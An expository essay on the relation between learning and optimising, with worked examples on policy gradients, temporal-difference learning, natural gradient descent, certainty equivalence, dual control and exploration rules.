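The busker's Sundays show that the first step is too strong. Without a baseline, half of his corrections go the wrong way, yet he learns to prefer the market because the corrections are right on average. Demski accepts that policy gradients need no critic, but as far as he can tell, the errors cancel only if the agent gets into the same situation again and again. That repetition is reasonable to assume for the busker, but less so for someone deciding whether to emigrate. A learner could do without a clean break between attempts by giving actions less credit the further back they lie, but it would still need many attempts.

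Demski offers evolution as another counterexample. Evolution improves policies directly, because creatures with worse policies leave fewer descendants. An animal can't learn this way during its life, since the process depends on individuals dying.

The second step is also weaker than it seems. The driver can correct her estimate of a road as soon as she has driven it, but the busker corrected his estimate for the station mostly by using another estimate. Predicting long-term reward has its own credit assignment problem, and temporal-difference learning is one way to deal with it.

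The third step also doesn't hold for all learning to act. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations, using the difference between their actions and the expert's as the learning signal. Such an agent corrects its actions as directly as the fruit seller corrects her verdicts on melons. Feedback that only evaluates is what makes learning to act hard, not the fact that the agent is learning actions.

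Demski's argument therefore doesn't prove that an agent must learn to predict before it can learn to act, but it does explain why most practical methods include some prediction. A critic let the busker learn from every Sunday, and a model let the driver evaluate a route she had never taken.

### Which position this supports

Reinforcement learning gives some support to the view that learning is a kind of optimisation. In *Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1990) wrote that engineering theories usually formulate learning as a search through an abstract space. Policy gradient methods fit that description well, because the learner uses experience to adjust its policy towards higher expected reward. But a busker who keeps to the same daily round can learn how much it earns without looking for a better one.

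There is also some support for the view that the two have different aims. Critics and models should match what happens, while actors and planners should bring about reward, and the hiker at the bridge shows the result of confusing these aims. But a value function doesn't fit neatly into either group. Designers sometimes add a bonus to the reward to guide a learner whose real rewards are rare. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A bonus of γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score for situations, avoids this because it doesn't change which policy is best. For a learner that keeps a table, adding this bonus is equivalent to starting with Φ as its estimate of the value of each situation. Designers can therefore put the same guidance in the objective or in the learner's initial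 estimate of future reward.

The best-supported position is that learning and optimising overlap, and how far they can be separated depends on the method. Suppose the driver starts to care about scenery instead of distance. If she has learned a model of the roads, she can keep what she knows about their routes and lengths, add what she knows about the views, and search for a new route. If she has only a Q-table, every number in it is a prediction about the shortest way to drive, so she has to learn new ones.

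## Whether every learning rule follows an objective

The busker may not be lowering any fixed loss when he uses his estimate for the market to correct his estimate for the station. If he can learn without lowering one, learning is not always a search for the best score. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that any rule that improves some numerical measure of performance, by continuous or small enough changes, can be described as steepest descent on a loss, given a suitable way to measure distance. This is compatible with other researchers' proofs that some popular learning rules are not the gradient of any function.

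### Improvement as steepest descent

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss most for the distance covered, so the direction depends on how we measure distance. Suppose a hillside slopes down to the east, and a path runs north-east through thick heather. The steepest way down is due east, but a walker may lose more height per unit of effort by taking the path, because the heather is hard to walk through.

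*Natural gradient descent* is steepest descent with distance measured by a chosen *metric*. The metric is a symmetric matrix M that gives each step x a squared length of xᵀMx. It must be *positive definite*, meaning that every nonzero step has a positive length. The update g satisfies M × g = y, where y is the negative gradient of the loss.

A small enough step lowers the loss if it makes an angle of less than 90° with y, or in other words if y·g is positive. For any such step, Shoji and colleagues construct a suitable metric. One version is

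M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + (I − ggᵀ/(g·g))

where I is the identity matrix. The first part turns g into y. The second turns g into zero, so it doesn't disturb this result, and it gives a positive length to any step that isn't parallel to g.

For the walker, the negative gradient is (1, 0), due east, and the update is (1, 1), north-east. So y·g = 1 and g·g = 2. The first part of M has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the second has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and their sum is

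| | |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (1, 0), as required. The squared length of a step (a, b) is a² + (a − b)²/2, which is positive unless both numbers are zero. The steps (1, 0) and (1, 1) both lower the loss by about 1 for each unit of a, but their lengths in this metric are 1.22 and 1, respectively. The path is therefore the steepest way down in this metric.

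Many other metrics would also work, including the one above with its second part doubled. The metric above distorts ordinary distance the least, because it has the lowest possible ratio between its largest and smallest stretching factors. That ratio is 1 for ordinary gradient descent, 5.8 for the walker's 45° and about 13,000 for a step at 89° to the downhill direction. At 90°, the step brings no initial improvement, and no metric works. Shoji and colleagues suggest using the inverse of the ratio to measure how similar a learning rule is to gradient descent.

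The proof covers all rules that change the parameters continuously and lower the loss. For rules that work in steps, it requires a smooth loss and small enough steps. The loss may also rise temporarily, as long as it is lower after some fixed time, because its average over that period then falls steadily. Shoji and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for any sequence of updates that brings an overall improvement.

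They also tried it on *feedback alignment*, a way of training neural networks that some researchers think is more plausible for brains than exact gradient descent. The network sends its errors back through fixed random connections, so its updates usually differ from the gradient. When they trained a small network this way to recognise handwritten digits, its average loss fell, and they could calculate the metric that related its updates to the gradient.

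### Rules that are not gradients

To see why some rules are not gradients, suppose that an update gives the slope of a hill, with one part for the slope to the east and another for the slope to the north. The eastward slope must change as one walks north at the same rate as the northward slope changes as one walks east. Otherwise, someone who walked around a small square could return to the starting point at a different height. Every smooth gradient has this symmetry, so a smooth update that lacks it is not a gradient.

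In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) apply the test to reinforcement learning. The correct policy gradient for discounted reward uses the discount twice, once to make later rewards count for less in the value of each action and again to give less weight to the agent's later decisions. Many programs leave out the second discount.

Suppose the busker decides whether to go to the market and then, once there, whether to play. He earns 1 if he goes and plays, and nothing otherwise. He goes with probability p and plays with probability q, and each probability has its own parameter. Without the second discount, the average update is

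(γ × p(1 − p) × q, p × q(1 − q))

If both probabilities are 0.5 and the discount γ is 0.9, the update is (0.1125, 0.125). Raising the second parameter increases the first number at a rate of 0.056, while raising the first parameter increases the second number at a rate of 0.063. These rates would be equal if the update were the gradient of some function, but the first is always 0.9 times the second, whatever the policy, so the update is not a gradient.

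Nota and Thomas's second example is more worrying. An agent chooses left or right twice, and a single parameter sets the probability of left both times. The first choice gives a reward of 1 for left and −1 for right. The second gives −2 for left and 2 for right, followed by a further reward of 100 for left and −100 for right. An agent that always goes left gets 99 in total, and one that always goes right gets −99.

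With a discount of 0, the agent credits each choice only with its immediate reward. The correct gradient would then count only the first choice and would favour left. The common update also counts the second choice, where right is better by 4, which outweighs left's advantage of 2 in the first. The agent shifts towards right until it almost never goes left. This is the worst possible policy, whether we count all the rewards or only the first. Nota and Thomas say that the same can happen in long tasks with a discount of 0.99, which is a normal setting.

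Nota and Thomas examined eight well-known algorithms from a popular software library and found that all eight left out the second discount, although only one of the original papers acknowledged it. The algorithms also differ from the simple update in other ways, so the proofs don't show that any of them will fail. The algorithms often work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question.

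### The busker's estimates

Etienne Barnard argued in 1993 that temporal-difference learning is not gradient descent either, and *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) argues the same for the usual linear version. Suppose the busker now plays at the station, then the market, then the park, and returns to the station the next morning. His correction for the station depends on his estimate for the market, with a slope of 0.9. His correction for the market depends on his estimate for the park but not on the one for the station, so the slope in the other direction is zero and the rule fails the symmetry test.

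If he only alternated between the station and the market, the correction to each estimate would depend on the other estimate in the same way, and the rule would pass the test. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) reports that, more generally, the average update is exactly a gradient when the process is reversible, meaning that the learner moves from each situation to any other as often as it moves back.

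Each correction could be described as a gradient step on its own loss, but that loss changes after every step, so this doesn't supply a single objective for the whole process. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) explains that the learner can be seen as treating its current target as fixed, taking one step towards it, and then calculating a new target. The process still has an endpoint. According to *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026), the average updates stop only when every estimate equals the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. With a discount below 1, only the true values satisfy this condition.

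The busker can reach these values even though he sometimes makes a good estimate worse. Suppose his estimates for the market and park are right but his estimate for the station is 2 too high. If he corrects all three at once, with a step size of 0.1, his error for the station falls to 1.8. His error for the park rises from 0 to 0.18, because he corrects it using his estimate for the station. The total squared error still falls, from 4 to 3.27.

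Temporal-difference learning doesn't always work this well. Suppose the busker estimates the values of only the station and the market, using a single number w. He values the station at w and the market at 2w. Neither place pays anything, so the right value of w is 0. If he corrects w only at the station, his target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is 0.8w more than his estimate. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% each time. Starting from 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 corrections.

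Gradient descent on the squared difference between estimate and target would take w to 0, because it would account for how lowering w also lowers the target. Making corrections at the market as often as at the station would also take w to 0. Nota and Thomas note that with linear estimates, temporal-difference learning converges under standard conditions if the learner updates its estimate for each situation as often as its policy visits that situation. That guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general.

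### Why both results are true

Whether an update is a gradient and whether it improves performance are separate questions, as the four examples show:

| Update | Gradient of some function? | Improves performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Going to the market and playing, without the second discount | No | Yes |
| Choosing left or right, with one parameter | Yes | No |
| Estimating three places by temporal differences | No | Yes |
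| Estimating two places with one number, corrected only at the station | Yes | No |

The two failures involve only one parameter, and any continuous update of one parameter is the slope of some function. The left-or-right agent climbs the function "minus twice the probability of left", although no one intended it to. An agent can therefore follow an objective in this sense without learning anything useful.

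Shoji and colleagues' theorem covers the two successes. In the first, the gradient of the busker's discounted earnings is (0.1125, 0.1125), and his update of (0.1125, 0.125) points in almost the same direction. The metric with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.9) turns the update into the gradient. In the third, small corrections reduce the total squared error whatever the errors are, so the rule is natural gradient descent on that total. The busker couldn't calculate the total because he doesn't know the true values. The theorem assumes improvement on a measure that may come entirely from an observer, whereas the symmetry test checks whether the update is the ordinary gradient of any function at all.

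### Does the theorem explain anything?

A description that fits every successful learner doesn't explain why any of them succeeds. We had to know which way the walker went before we could construct her metric. If she had gone south-east, along (1, −1), the same formula would have given a metric with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and south-east would have been the steepest way down under that metric.

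The loss is no easier to identify. A step of (1, 1) also lowers a loss whose negative gradient is (0, 1), and another whose negative gradient is (2, −1). So a learner's improvement on one measure doesn't show that it is optimising that measure. For example, a child who reads every day makes fewer mistakes and has fewer unread books, but reducing the number of unread books may not be her aim.

The theorem excludes learning rules that repeatedly take the parameters round in a circle, because no fixed loss can keep falling throughout the cycle. It no longer excludes them if the loss may depend on time, since a loss equal to minus the elapsed time always falls.

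Shoji and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes". This seems too strong. Someone could try random changes and keep those that lower the loss without calculating a gradient. If she kept the step (1, 1), the theorem would give the same metric as before.

The theorem is more useful in debates about the brain. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains follow exact gradients, but the theorem shows that this doesn't by itself put the brain's learning in a different mathematical class. It is then more useful to ask which metric a brain uses, and whether a simple one fits many of its updates. The busker's metric with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.9) passes this test because it is the same for every policy, so we can use it to predict updates we haven't yet seen.

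### Deriving rules instead of redescribing them

Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, start with the problem the learner faces and work out which rule is best for it. In the simplest case, the learner wants to reduce its loss but pays a cost for large changes. If the slope of the loss is 4, it chooses the change d that minimises

d²/(2η) + 4d

where η sets how cheap changes are. With η = 0.1, the minimum is at d = −0.4, which is an ordinary gradient step. If changing some parameters costs more than changing others, the best step is a natural gradient step. The metric now comes from the costs, which we can specify before seeing what the learner does.

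Vastola and colleagues extend this to whole paths through the parameters, adding up the loss and the cost of change over time with a discount on the future. Different assumptions then lead to different rules:

- A learner that gives little weight to the future should use gradient descent.
- A learner that plans further ahead should use *momentum*, which means continuing partly in the direction of its recent steps.
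- A learner that is uncertain about the shape of the loss should use something like Adam, a popular training method that takes smaller steps when recent gradients vary a lot.

A learner that plans ahead can also benefit from increasing the loss for a while. In one simulation, the learner started in the shallower of two valleys in the loss, and the best path took it over the ridge into the deeper one.

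Some of the best learning rules do not follow a gradient. Suppose the parameters drift by themselves, as the strength of a connection in the brain might, and the learner can only push against the drift. If the drift tends to carry the parameters in circles, the best path may be a spiral, and it may end somewhere other than the lowest loss. The learner minimises an objective defined over its whole path, although its individual updates are not the gradient of any function. A rule can therefore fail the symmetry test and still have an objective.

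This framework partly answers the triviality objection, because researchers can sometimes check its assumptions separately, for example by measuring how connections change when no learning is taking place. Without such a check, inventing a drift to fit whatever a learner does explains no more than inventing a metric. The framework also suggests new learning rules. One generally did better than ordinary gradient descent in training small networks to classify images, but no better than Adam and sometimes worse. Vastola and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of the best rule ignores memory and computing time, which matter a great deal in practice.

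### Disturbing the system and looking inside it

Alex Flint proposes a test that doesn't require us to guess an objective. In *The ground of optimization*, he defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of targets, and still does so if disturbed on the way. His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, it still reaches the right answer. Billiard balls fail the test, because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all stop.

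The busker's estimates for his three places pass Flint's test. If all three were doubled, further experience would bring them back to the true values, even though his rule is not a gradient. His single number w fails because it moves away from 0 almost wherever it starts. The left-or-right agent also passes, because its policy moves towards always going right, whatever ordinary policy it starts with. We can use Flint's test to establish that a system has a target, but not to judge whether the target is any good.

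Flint's account does not easily fit a driver who adds up the lengths of four routes and takes the shortest. If someone changed one of her totals while she was working, she might choose the wrong route, yet she is clearly optimising. Flint allows a system to be robust to some disturbances and fragile to others, but one then has to decide which disturbances should count.

Daniel Filan thinks we should look at how a system works inside to decide whether it is an optimiser. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, he criticises definitions that say a system optimises any quantity that would be much lower without it. His income would be much lower without his liver, but his liver is not optimising his income. The same criticism applies to inferring a learner's objective from a measure on which it happens to improve.

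In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds cases of optimisers that such definitions leave out. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, and a second one would take over if it broke. Removing the first would not change the temperature, although the first was controlling it. Filan would like a definition that people could apply by reading a program's code, but in a later review of his first post he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

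Neither approach is a test for learning. Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimising system, although the ball learns nothing. The busker differs from the ball because his experience determines where his estimates end up. If he starts to earn twice as much at the market, his estimates will move towards new values without anyone changing his rule, while the ball will keep rolling to the same place until someone reshapes the valley.

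## When estimating and acting can be separated

What the busker learns depends on where he plays, so he has a reason to choose a place partly for what he would learn there. A much simpler method would be to make the best estimate he can from the data he has, then choose a place as if that estimate were true and he would learn nothing more. Control theorists, who study how to steer machines and industrial processes, have worked out some of the conditions under which this method is also the best one.

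### A boat in fog

A pilot wants to keep a boat in the middle of a wide river, but fog hides the banks. Each minute she moves the boat sideways by u metres, and the current then shifts it by a random amount with a variance of 1. A sensor measures the new position with a random error that also has a variance of 1. Both random amounts are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve. Her penalty for the minute is the boat's squared distance from the middle at the end of the minute, plus u².

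She estimates that the boat is x̂ metres to the right of the middle, and the variance of her error is P. Her expected cost for one minute is

2(u + x̂/2)² + x̂²/2 + P + 1

Only the first term contains u. If her estimate is 4, her best move is 2 metres to the left, just as it would be if she knew the boat was at 4. Her uncertainty raises her expected cost without changing her best move. She acts optimally by treating her best estimate as the truth, a property called *certainty equivalence*.

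On a longer trip, she also has to consider whether a move will affect how well she knows her position later. She updates her estimate with a *Kalman filter*, which is Bayes' rule applied to problems of this kind. If P is 1, the current raises her variance to 2. The filter then moves her estimate 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds, of the way from the predicted position to the reading, and lowers her variance to 2/3. If she predicted 2 and the sensor reads 5, her new estimate is 4. None of these variances depends on u, so she could calculate them all before leaving the dock.

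According to the *separation principle*, combining a Kalman filter with the best controller for a known position is optimal for this problem and for others with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves this by rewriting the total expected cost as a part that the controller cannot affect plus a squared term that it can reduce to zero. The best move is always −K × x̂, where x̂ is the filter's estimate of the position and K is the multiplier from the problem with a known position.

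The same work treats estimation and control as different optimisation problems. The filter minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, and the controller minimises the cost of the trip. The theorem therefore fits the view that learning and acting have different objectives, but it is not evidence that learning works without optimisation.

Certainty equivalence can fail if the cost is not quadratic. If there were rocks along the right bank, for example, the pilot should keep further to the left the less sure she was of her position. She could no longer act as if her estimate were true, but estimation and control would still be separate tasks, because she could run the same filter and her moves would not affect its accuracy. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that separation also holds for linear systems with noise that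 is not Gaussian, although the best estimate is then harder to calculate.

### Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition

In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse stated a general condition for certainty equivalence. They kept the linear dynamics and quadratic cost but allowed any kind of sensor. An action has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state of the world and how uncertain the agent will be. According to their theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the agent's past actions do not affect the variance of its estimate.

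One direction of the theorem follows from the pilot's formula. If her moves cannot affect P now or later, every term containing P is constant, so she can ignore P when choosing a move.

The converse is that if certainty equivalence is always optimal, there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in the proof. Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued that if a move affected later uncertainty, the loss from that uncertainty would have to be lowest at exactly the certainty-equivalent move. They thought this impossible because the certainty-equivalent move changes with the penalty on moving, while the loss from later uncertainty does not. But if the pilot's estimate is zero, her certainty-equivalent move is zero whatever the penalty, so the contradiction does not arise in that case.

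Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample uses this gap. Suppose the pilot has two moves left. She has no reading before the first, and her estimate is 0 with a variance of 1. Before the second, a sensor will show only whether she is left or right of the middle. If she stays put, the two readings are equally likely, and her expected variance afterwards is 0.73. If she first moves 2 metres to the right, the sensor will almost certainly read "right", and her expected variance is 1.41. Her move affects what she will know, so it has a dual effect. But staying put is best for both the cost and the information, so she loses nothing by ignoring that effect.

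The useful half of the theorem still holds, so an agent whose actions cannot affect its uncertainty can safely act on its estimates. Derpich and Yüksel also prove that a weaker condition is enough. Their condition has to hold only for a restricted set of actions, while the original must hold for every possible sequence of actions, including those no sensible controller would choose.

### Sensors that depend on what the agent does

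Corva (2026), an independent researcher, gives a simple example of a dual effect in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. His numbers fit the boat. The pilot's estimate is 0 with a variance of 1, which the current will raise to 2, and she can either stay or move 2 metres. If the sensor's error has a variance of R, the information she expects from the next reading is

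½ × log[(2 + R)/R]

in units called nats, which use natural logarithms. With an ordinary sensor, R is 1 wherever she goes. Now suppose that the sensor gets worse away from the middle, so that R is 1 plus the square of her distance from it.

| | Stay | Move 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Information with fixed noise | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| R when noise grows with distance | 1 | 5 |
| Weight the filter gives to the reading | 2/3 | 2/7 |
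| Information when noise grows with distance | 0.55 | 0.17 |

With fixed noise, she learns the same amount whatever she does, so an agent in her position that minimises expected free energy would choose only by its preferences. With the other sensor, staying is about three times as informative as moving.

The arithmetic is right, but the figures are approximate because Corva's agent uses the noise at the position it predicts, and the pilot might be some distance from there. R averages 3 over her possible positions if she stays and 7 if she moves. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.26 nats for staying and 0.13 for moving, so she learns more by staying still.

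Certainty equivalence can give poor results when actions affect the sensor. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, study sensors whose sensitivity depends on the action. Suppose the boat's motor also powers its sensor, so that the sensitivity is 3 + u. The pilot has two moves left and estimates that she is at 5, and the costs are as before. The certainty-equivalent first move is −3, which would switch the sensor off. If the variance of her estimate is 1 and that of the sensor's noise is 0.05, −3 is worse than any move close to it. Her best first move is then about −2.78 or −3.22, either of which lets the sensor work a little and lowers her expected cost by 0.125 compared with −3.

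In another of their cases, the sensor works only when the motor is running. A pilot following certainty equivalence does nothing if she first estimates that she is in the middle. She then gets no information, so she keeps the same estimate and continues to do nothing, however far the boat drifts. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) finds that for sensors of this type the usual controller is sometimes optimal, sometimes worse than optimal and sometimes at a local maximum of the cost, and concludes that it is not generally reliable.

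Sattar and colleagues prove that the Kalman filter still gives the best estimate in all these cases, provided that its calculation includes the pilot's moves. The calculation doesn't require her reasons for making them, so the estimator can still work without information about the controller's objective. But the controller now has to account for the uncertainty in the estimates.

Certainty equivalence can fail for reasons other than dual effects. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) mentions a counterexample by Hans Witsenhausen, where the difficulty is that two controllers cannot share what they know.

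### A commuter with two routes

In 1960, Alexander Feldbaum introduced *dual control*, which means choosing actions both to steer a system and to experiment on it. A controller has to do both when the system is partly unknown, so that it can steer better later.

A commuter who has just moved house can take either of two routes. Route A takes 20 minutes. Route B takes either 14 or 30 minutes, the same every day, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her best estimate for route B is therefore 22 minutes. If she treats this estimate as the truth, she takes route A every day and never learns how long route B takes.

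If she will make the trip only once, she should take route A. If she will make it twice, taking A both times adds up to 40 minutes. Trying B on the first day takes 22 minutes on average. On the second day, she takes B if it was fast and A if it was not, which averages (14 + 20)/2 = 17 minutes. The average total is 39 minutes, so she should try B first even though she expects it to be slower than A.

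| Number of trips | Always route A | Try route B first | If she knew about B from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | 40 | 39 | 34 |
| 10 | 200 | 175 | 170 |

She explores only to save time, not because she is curious about route B or gets a bonus for trying new roads. Whether she should explore also depends on how much she cares about the future. Over two trips, exploring adds 2 minutes today and saves an average of 3 tomorrow, so she should explore only if a minute tomorrow matters to her more than two-thirds as much as a minute today.

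A *Bayes-adaptive decision process* makes this reasoning general. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent's beliefs become part of the state it plans over. The best achievable value in situation s with beliefs b is

V(s, b) = highest over actions a of {R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′, b′)]}

where R(s, a) is the expected reward, γ is the discount, s′ is the next situation and b′ is what the agent will believe after seeing the result. The commuter has three possible states of belief about route B: unknown, fast and slow. With one trip left, they are worth −20, −14 and −20 minutes. With two trips left and no knowledge of B, route A gives −20 − 20 = −40, and route B gives −22 + (−14 − 20)/2 = −39.

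When results vary from day to day, the beliefs can be counts. Suppose the commuter is learning how often a level crossing is open, and starts with a count of 1 for open and 1 for shut. After finding it open on three mornings and shut on one, she has counts of 4 and 2, so she predicts a 4/6 probability that it will be open. Each morning adds 1 to one of the counts, and she can plan for either result.

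In this formulation, a single objective determines how the agent acts and which evidence it collects. Bayes' rule then determines how the agent updates its belief from b to b′, without using the agent's preferences. Learning and optimising therefore overlap in the choice of what to observe.

### Learning too little by acting well

The commuter learns nothing about route B because she never takes it, but an agent that keeps getting new data can also fail to learn what it needs. *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* studies a decision maker who sets a control, such as a dial, without knowing how strongly the result responds to it. If the decision maker always acts on the latest estimate, the estimates have a positive probability of settling on a wrong value that further observations do not correct.

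*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) points out a related difficulty, which is that nearly optimal controllers may not produce enough information to identify the optimal one. Suppose the boat's next position is a × (position) + b × (move), apart from noise, and the pilot doesn't know a or b. She always moves by minus half her position and finds that her distance from the middle halves every minute. This fits both a = 1, b = 1 and a = 1.5, b = 2. To bring the boat to the middle in a single minute, she should move by minus her whole position in the first case and by minus three-quarters of it in the second. She can't tell which case is right until she varies her response.

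### When there is no need to experiment

An agent may have no reason to experiment even when its actions affect what it knows. Suppose a colleague has promised to tell the commuter tonight how long route B takes. Her two trips will take 20 + 17 = 37 minutes on average if she takes A today, and 39 if she tries B. She should therefore act on her estimate and take A, although trying B would still teach her something.

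Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. Their agent chooses an action u and observes θ × u plus noise, where θ is an unknown number. If its variance for θ is P before the action, the variance afterwards is P/(1 + P × u²), so the agent learns more from larger actions. With P = 1, an action of 1 halves the variance and an action of 0 leaves it unchanged.

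Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition fails here, but certainty equivalence can still be optimal for a particular step. Wang and colleagues assume that the certainty-equivalent action has the lowest immediate cost, so it is the best action whenever the expected future cost is the same for every action. They show, under some technical conditions, that this happens exactly when the future cost equals the average of what it would be if the agent knew θ. This is true for the commuter with the helpful colleague, because she will know about route B tomorrow whatever she does today.

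This result covers a single step of planning. Showing that the agent should act on its estimates throughout would require checking every step. Wang and colleagues note that this is difficult, because even their simple problem generally has no formula for the future costs.

### Controllers that explore until they know enough

Anders Rantzer has found explicit solutions to two dual control problems that concern the worst case instead of the average. An imaginary opponent chooses the unknown facts about the system and the disturbances to make the controller do as badly as possible, but is penalised for the disturbances.

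In the problem that Rantzer (2025) solves in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, the state x grows or shrinks by a known factor α at each step and turns in an unknown but fixed way. The controller also doesn't know whether its pushes work forwards or backwards. It keeps a number y that measures how strongly past data support the best-fitting model, and compares it with a threshold:

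- If y is at least 2|αx|², the controller treats the best-fitting model as the truth.
- If y is lower, it makes part of its push random.

The threshold rises with the size of x, so the further the state is from its target, the more evidence the controller needs before acting on its estimate.

The average push equals the certainty-equivalent push multiplied by the ratio of y to the threshold, but the average squared size of the push stays the same. If the state is one-dimensional and the controller has half the required evidence, it could make the certainty-equivalent push with probability 75% and the opposite push with probability 25%. Randomness helps because the opponent could choose the facts that make a predictable push fail.

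In Rantzer's simulations, the controller brought a 10-dimensional system to its target after almost exactly 10 steps and a 100-dimensional system after almost exactly 100. At that point, it had enough data to estimate the system in every direction. Its estimates then improved more slowly, because a system that stays near its target produces less data.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) allows more uncertainty about how the controller's input affects the system, but assumes that there is only one input and that the system's behaviour without it is known. The solution guarantees a limit on the total cost relative to the disturbances. In a simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps, because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then applied one random input, which was enough for it to learn the input's effect quickly. Once this controller has enough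 data, it simply acts on its estimates.

These controllers explore for a different reason from the commuter. If she wanted only to minimise her longest possible total time over two trips, she would never try route B, since that could take 30 + 20 = 50 minutes instead of 40. Rantzer's controllers explore because staying uncertain about the system is more dangerous than experimenting on it. When α is greater than 1 in the 2025 problem, no fixed linear controller can keep the system stable in every possible case.

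Both solutions depend on strong assumptions. In both problems, the controller measures the whole state without error. In the 2025 problem, its pushes also carry no penalty, and their effect is known except for its sign. The 2025 paper also says that two inequalities in its proof need more explanation. The results show that exploring first and then acting on estimates can follow from a single objective, but not that it does so in most problems.

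### Exploring by rule

Someone might object that this has little to do with real agents, because they cannot calculate the best plan. The commuter has only three states of belief to consider, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that when every situation can lead to every other, the number of combinations of situation and belief grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five situations and ten steps, there are nearly 10 million combinations. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* likewise describes the optimal dual controller as intractable in general.

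Practical agents therefore usually fit a model, act on it, and add exploration by some rule. Examples are choosing at random some of the time and Thompson sampling. In larger problems, Thompson sampling means drawing one model at random from the posterior, working out the best policy for that model, and following it for a while. Until the commuter has tried route B, this rule has her take it half the time, because she gives it an even chance of being the faster route. Her expected totals are:

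| Rule | Two trips | Ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always act on the estimate | 40 | 200 |
| Choose at random 10% of the time | 40.1 | 195.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 40 | 178 |
| Best plan | 39 | 175 |

Random choice does badly because she seldom tries route B and, if she finds that it takes 30 minutes, still takes it one day in twenty. Thompson sampling comes close to the best plan over ten trips. It gains nothing over two trips because it doesn't account for how many trips remain, so she may try route B on the last day, when she can no longer use what she learns.

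A third rule, which Richard Dearden and colleagues proposed in 1999, adds an estimate of the value of information to each action's expected reward. If the commuter applies it to each trip separately, route B gets a bonus of 3 minutes, because it has an even chance of being 6 minutes faster than A. Its score is −22 + 3 = −19, which beats A's −20, so she tries it. But Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn that the rule involves looking only one step ahead. If route A took 18 minutes, the bonus would be 2 and she would never try B, although trying it would save her a total of 14 minutes on average over ten trips.

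*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* similarly uses bonuses for systems like the boat with unknown a and b. The bonus directs the controller towards actions that reduce its uncertainty, and the controller is about as simple to design as one that doesn't explore.

The objection is right about most working systems. They explore because a designer added a rule telling them to, and the agent doesn't work out that exploring will improve its results. But this doesn't make exploration a separate aim. The designer has to choose between rules, and the reason to prefer Thompson sampling to random choice for ten trips is that the commuter spends about 18 fewer minutes on the road.

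## Whether learning is enough for optimising, and optimising requires learning

The commuter could find out about route B by driving it, but someone who has to choose from old records can't gather new data. Even if she fits a good model to the records, searching it for the best option can fail badly. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) proved in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* that this can happen even when the objective is easy to learn and would be easy to optimise if she knew it.

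### A hundred adverts

A charity can afford 100 adverts and wants as many people as possible to see at least one. Each advert can go in a newsletter or be a letter to one person. Ten publishers each produce 100 newsletters with 500 readers apiece, and nobody subscribes to newsletters from more than one publisher. One publisher's newsletters all have different readers, while at each of the other nine, the same 500 people subscribe to all 100. The charity doesn't know which publisher is the exception. It would reach 50,000 people by placing all its adverts with that publisher, but only 500 by placing them all with any of the others.

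The charity does have records of many past campaigns. The small ones used at most one newsletter from each publisher and reached 500 people per newsletter. The large ones sent every reader a letter, so they reached everyone. A model that predicts "500 people per newsletter, or everyone if everyone gets a letter" fits all these records and will be right about any new campaign of either kind. But it also predicts that 100 adverts with any of the ten publishers will reach 50,000 people. Placing ten adverts with each publisher reaches 9,500 people, which is 19% of what is possible, and no other plan does better on average.

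Small trials would solve the problem. The charity could place two adverts with one publisher at a time and see whether they reached 500 people or 1,000. It would need nine trials at most.

### Learnable, optimisable, but not from samples

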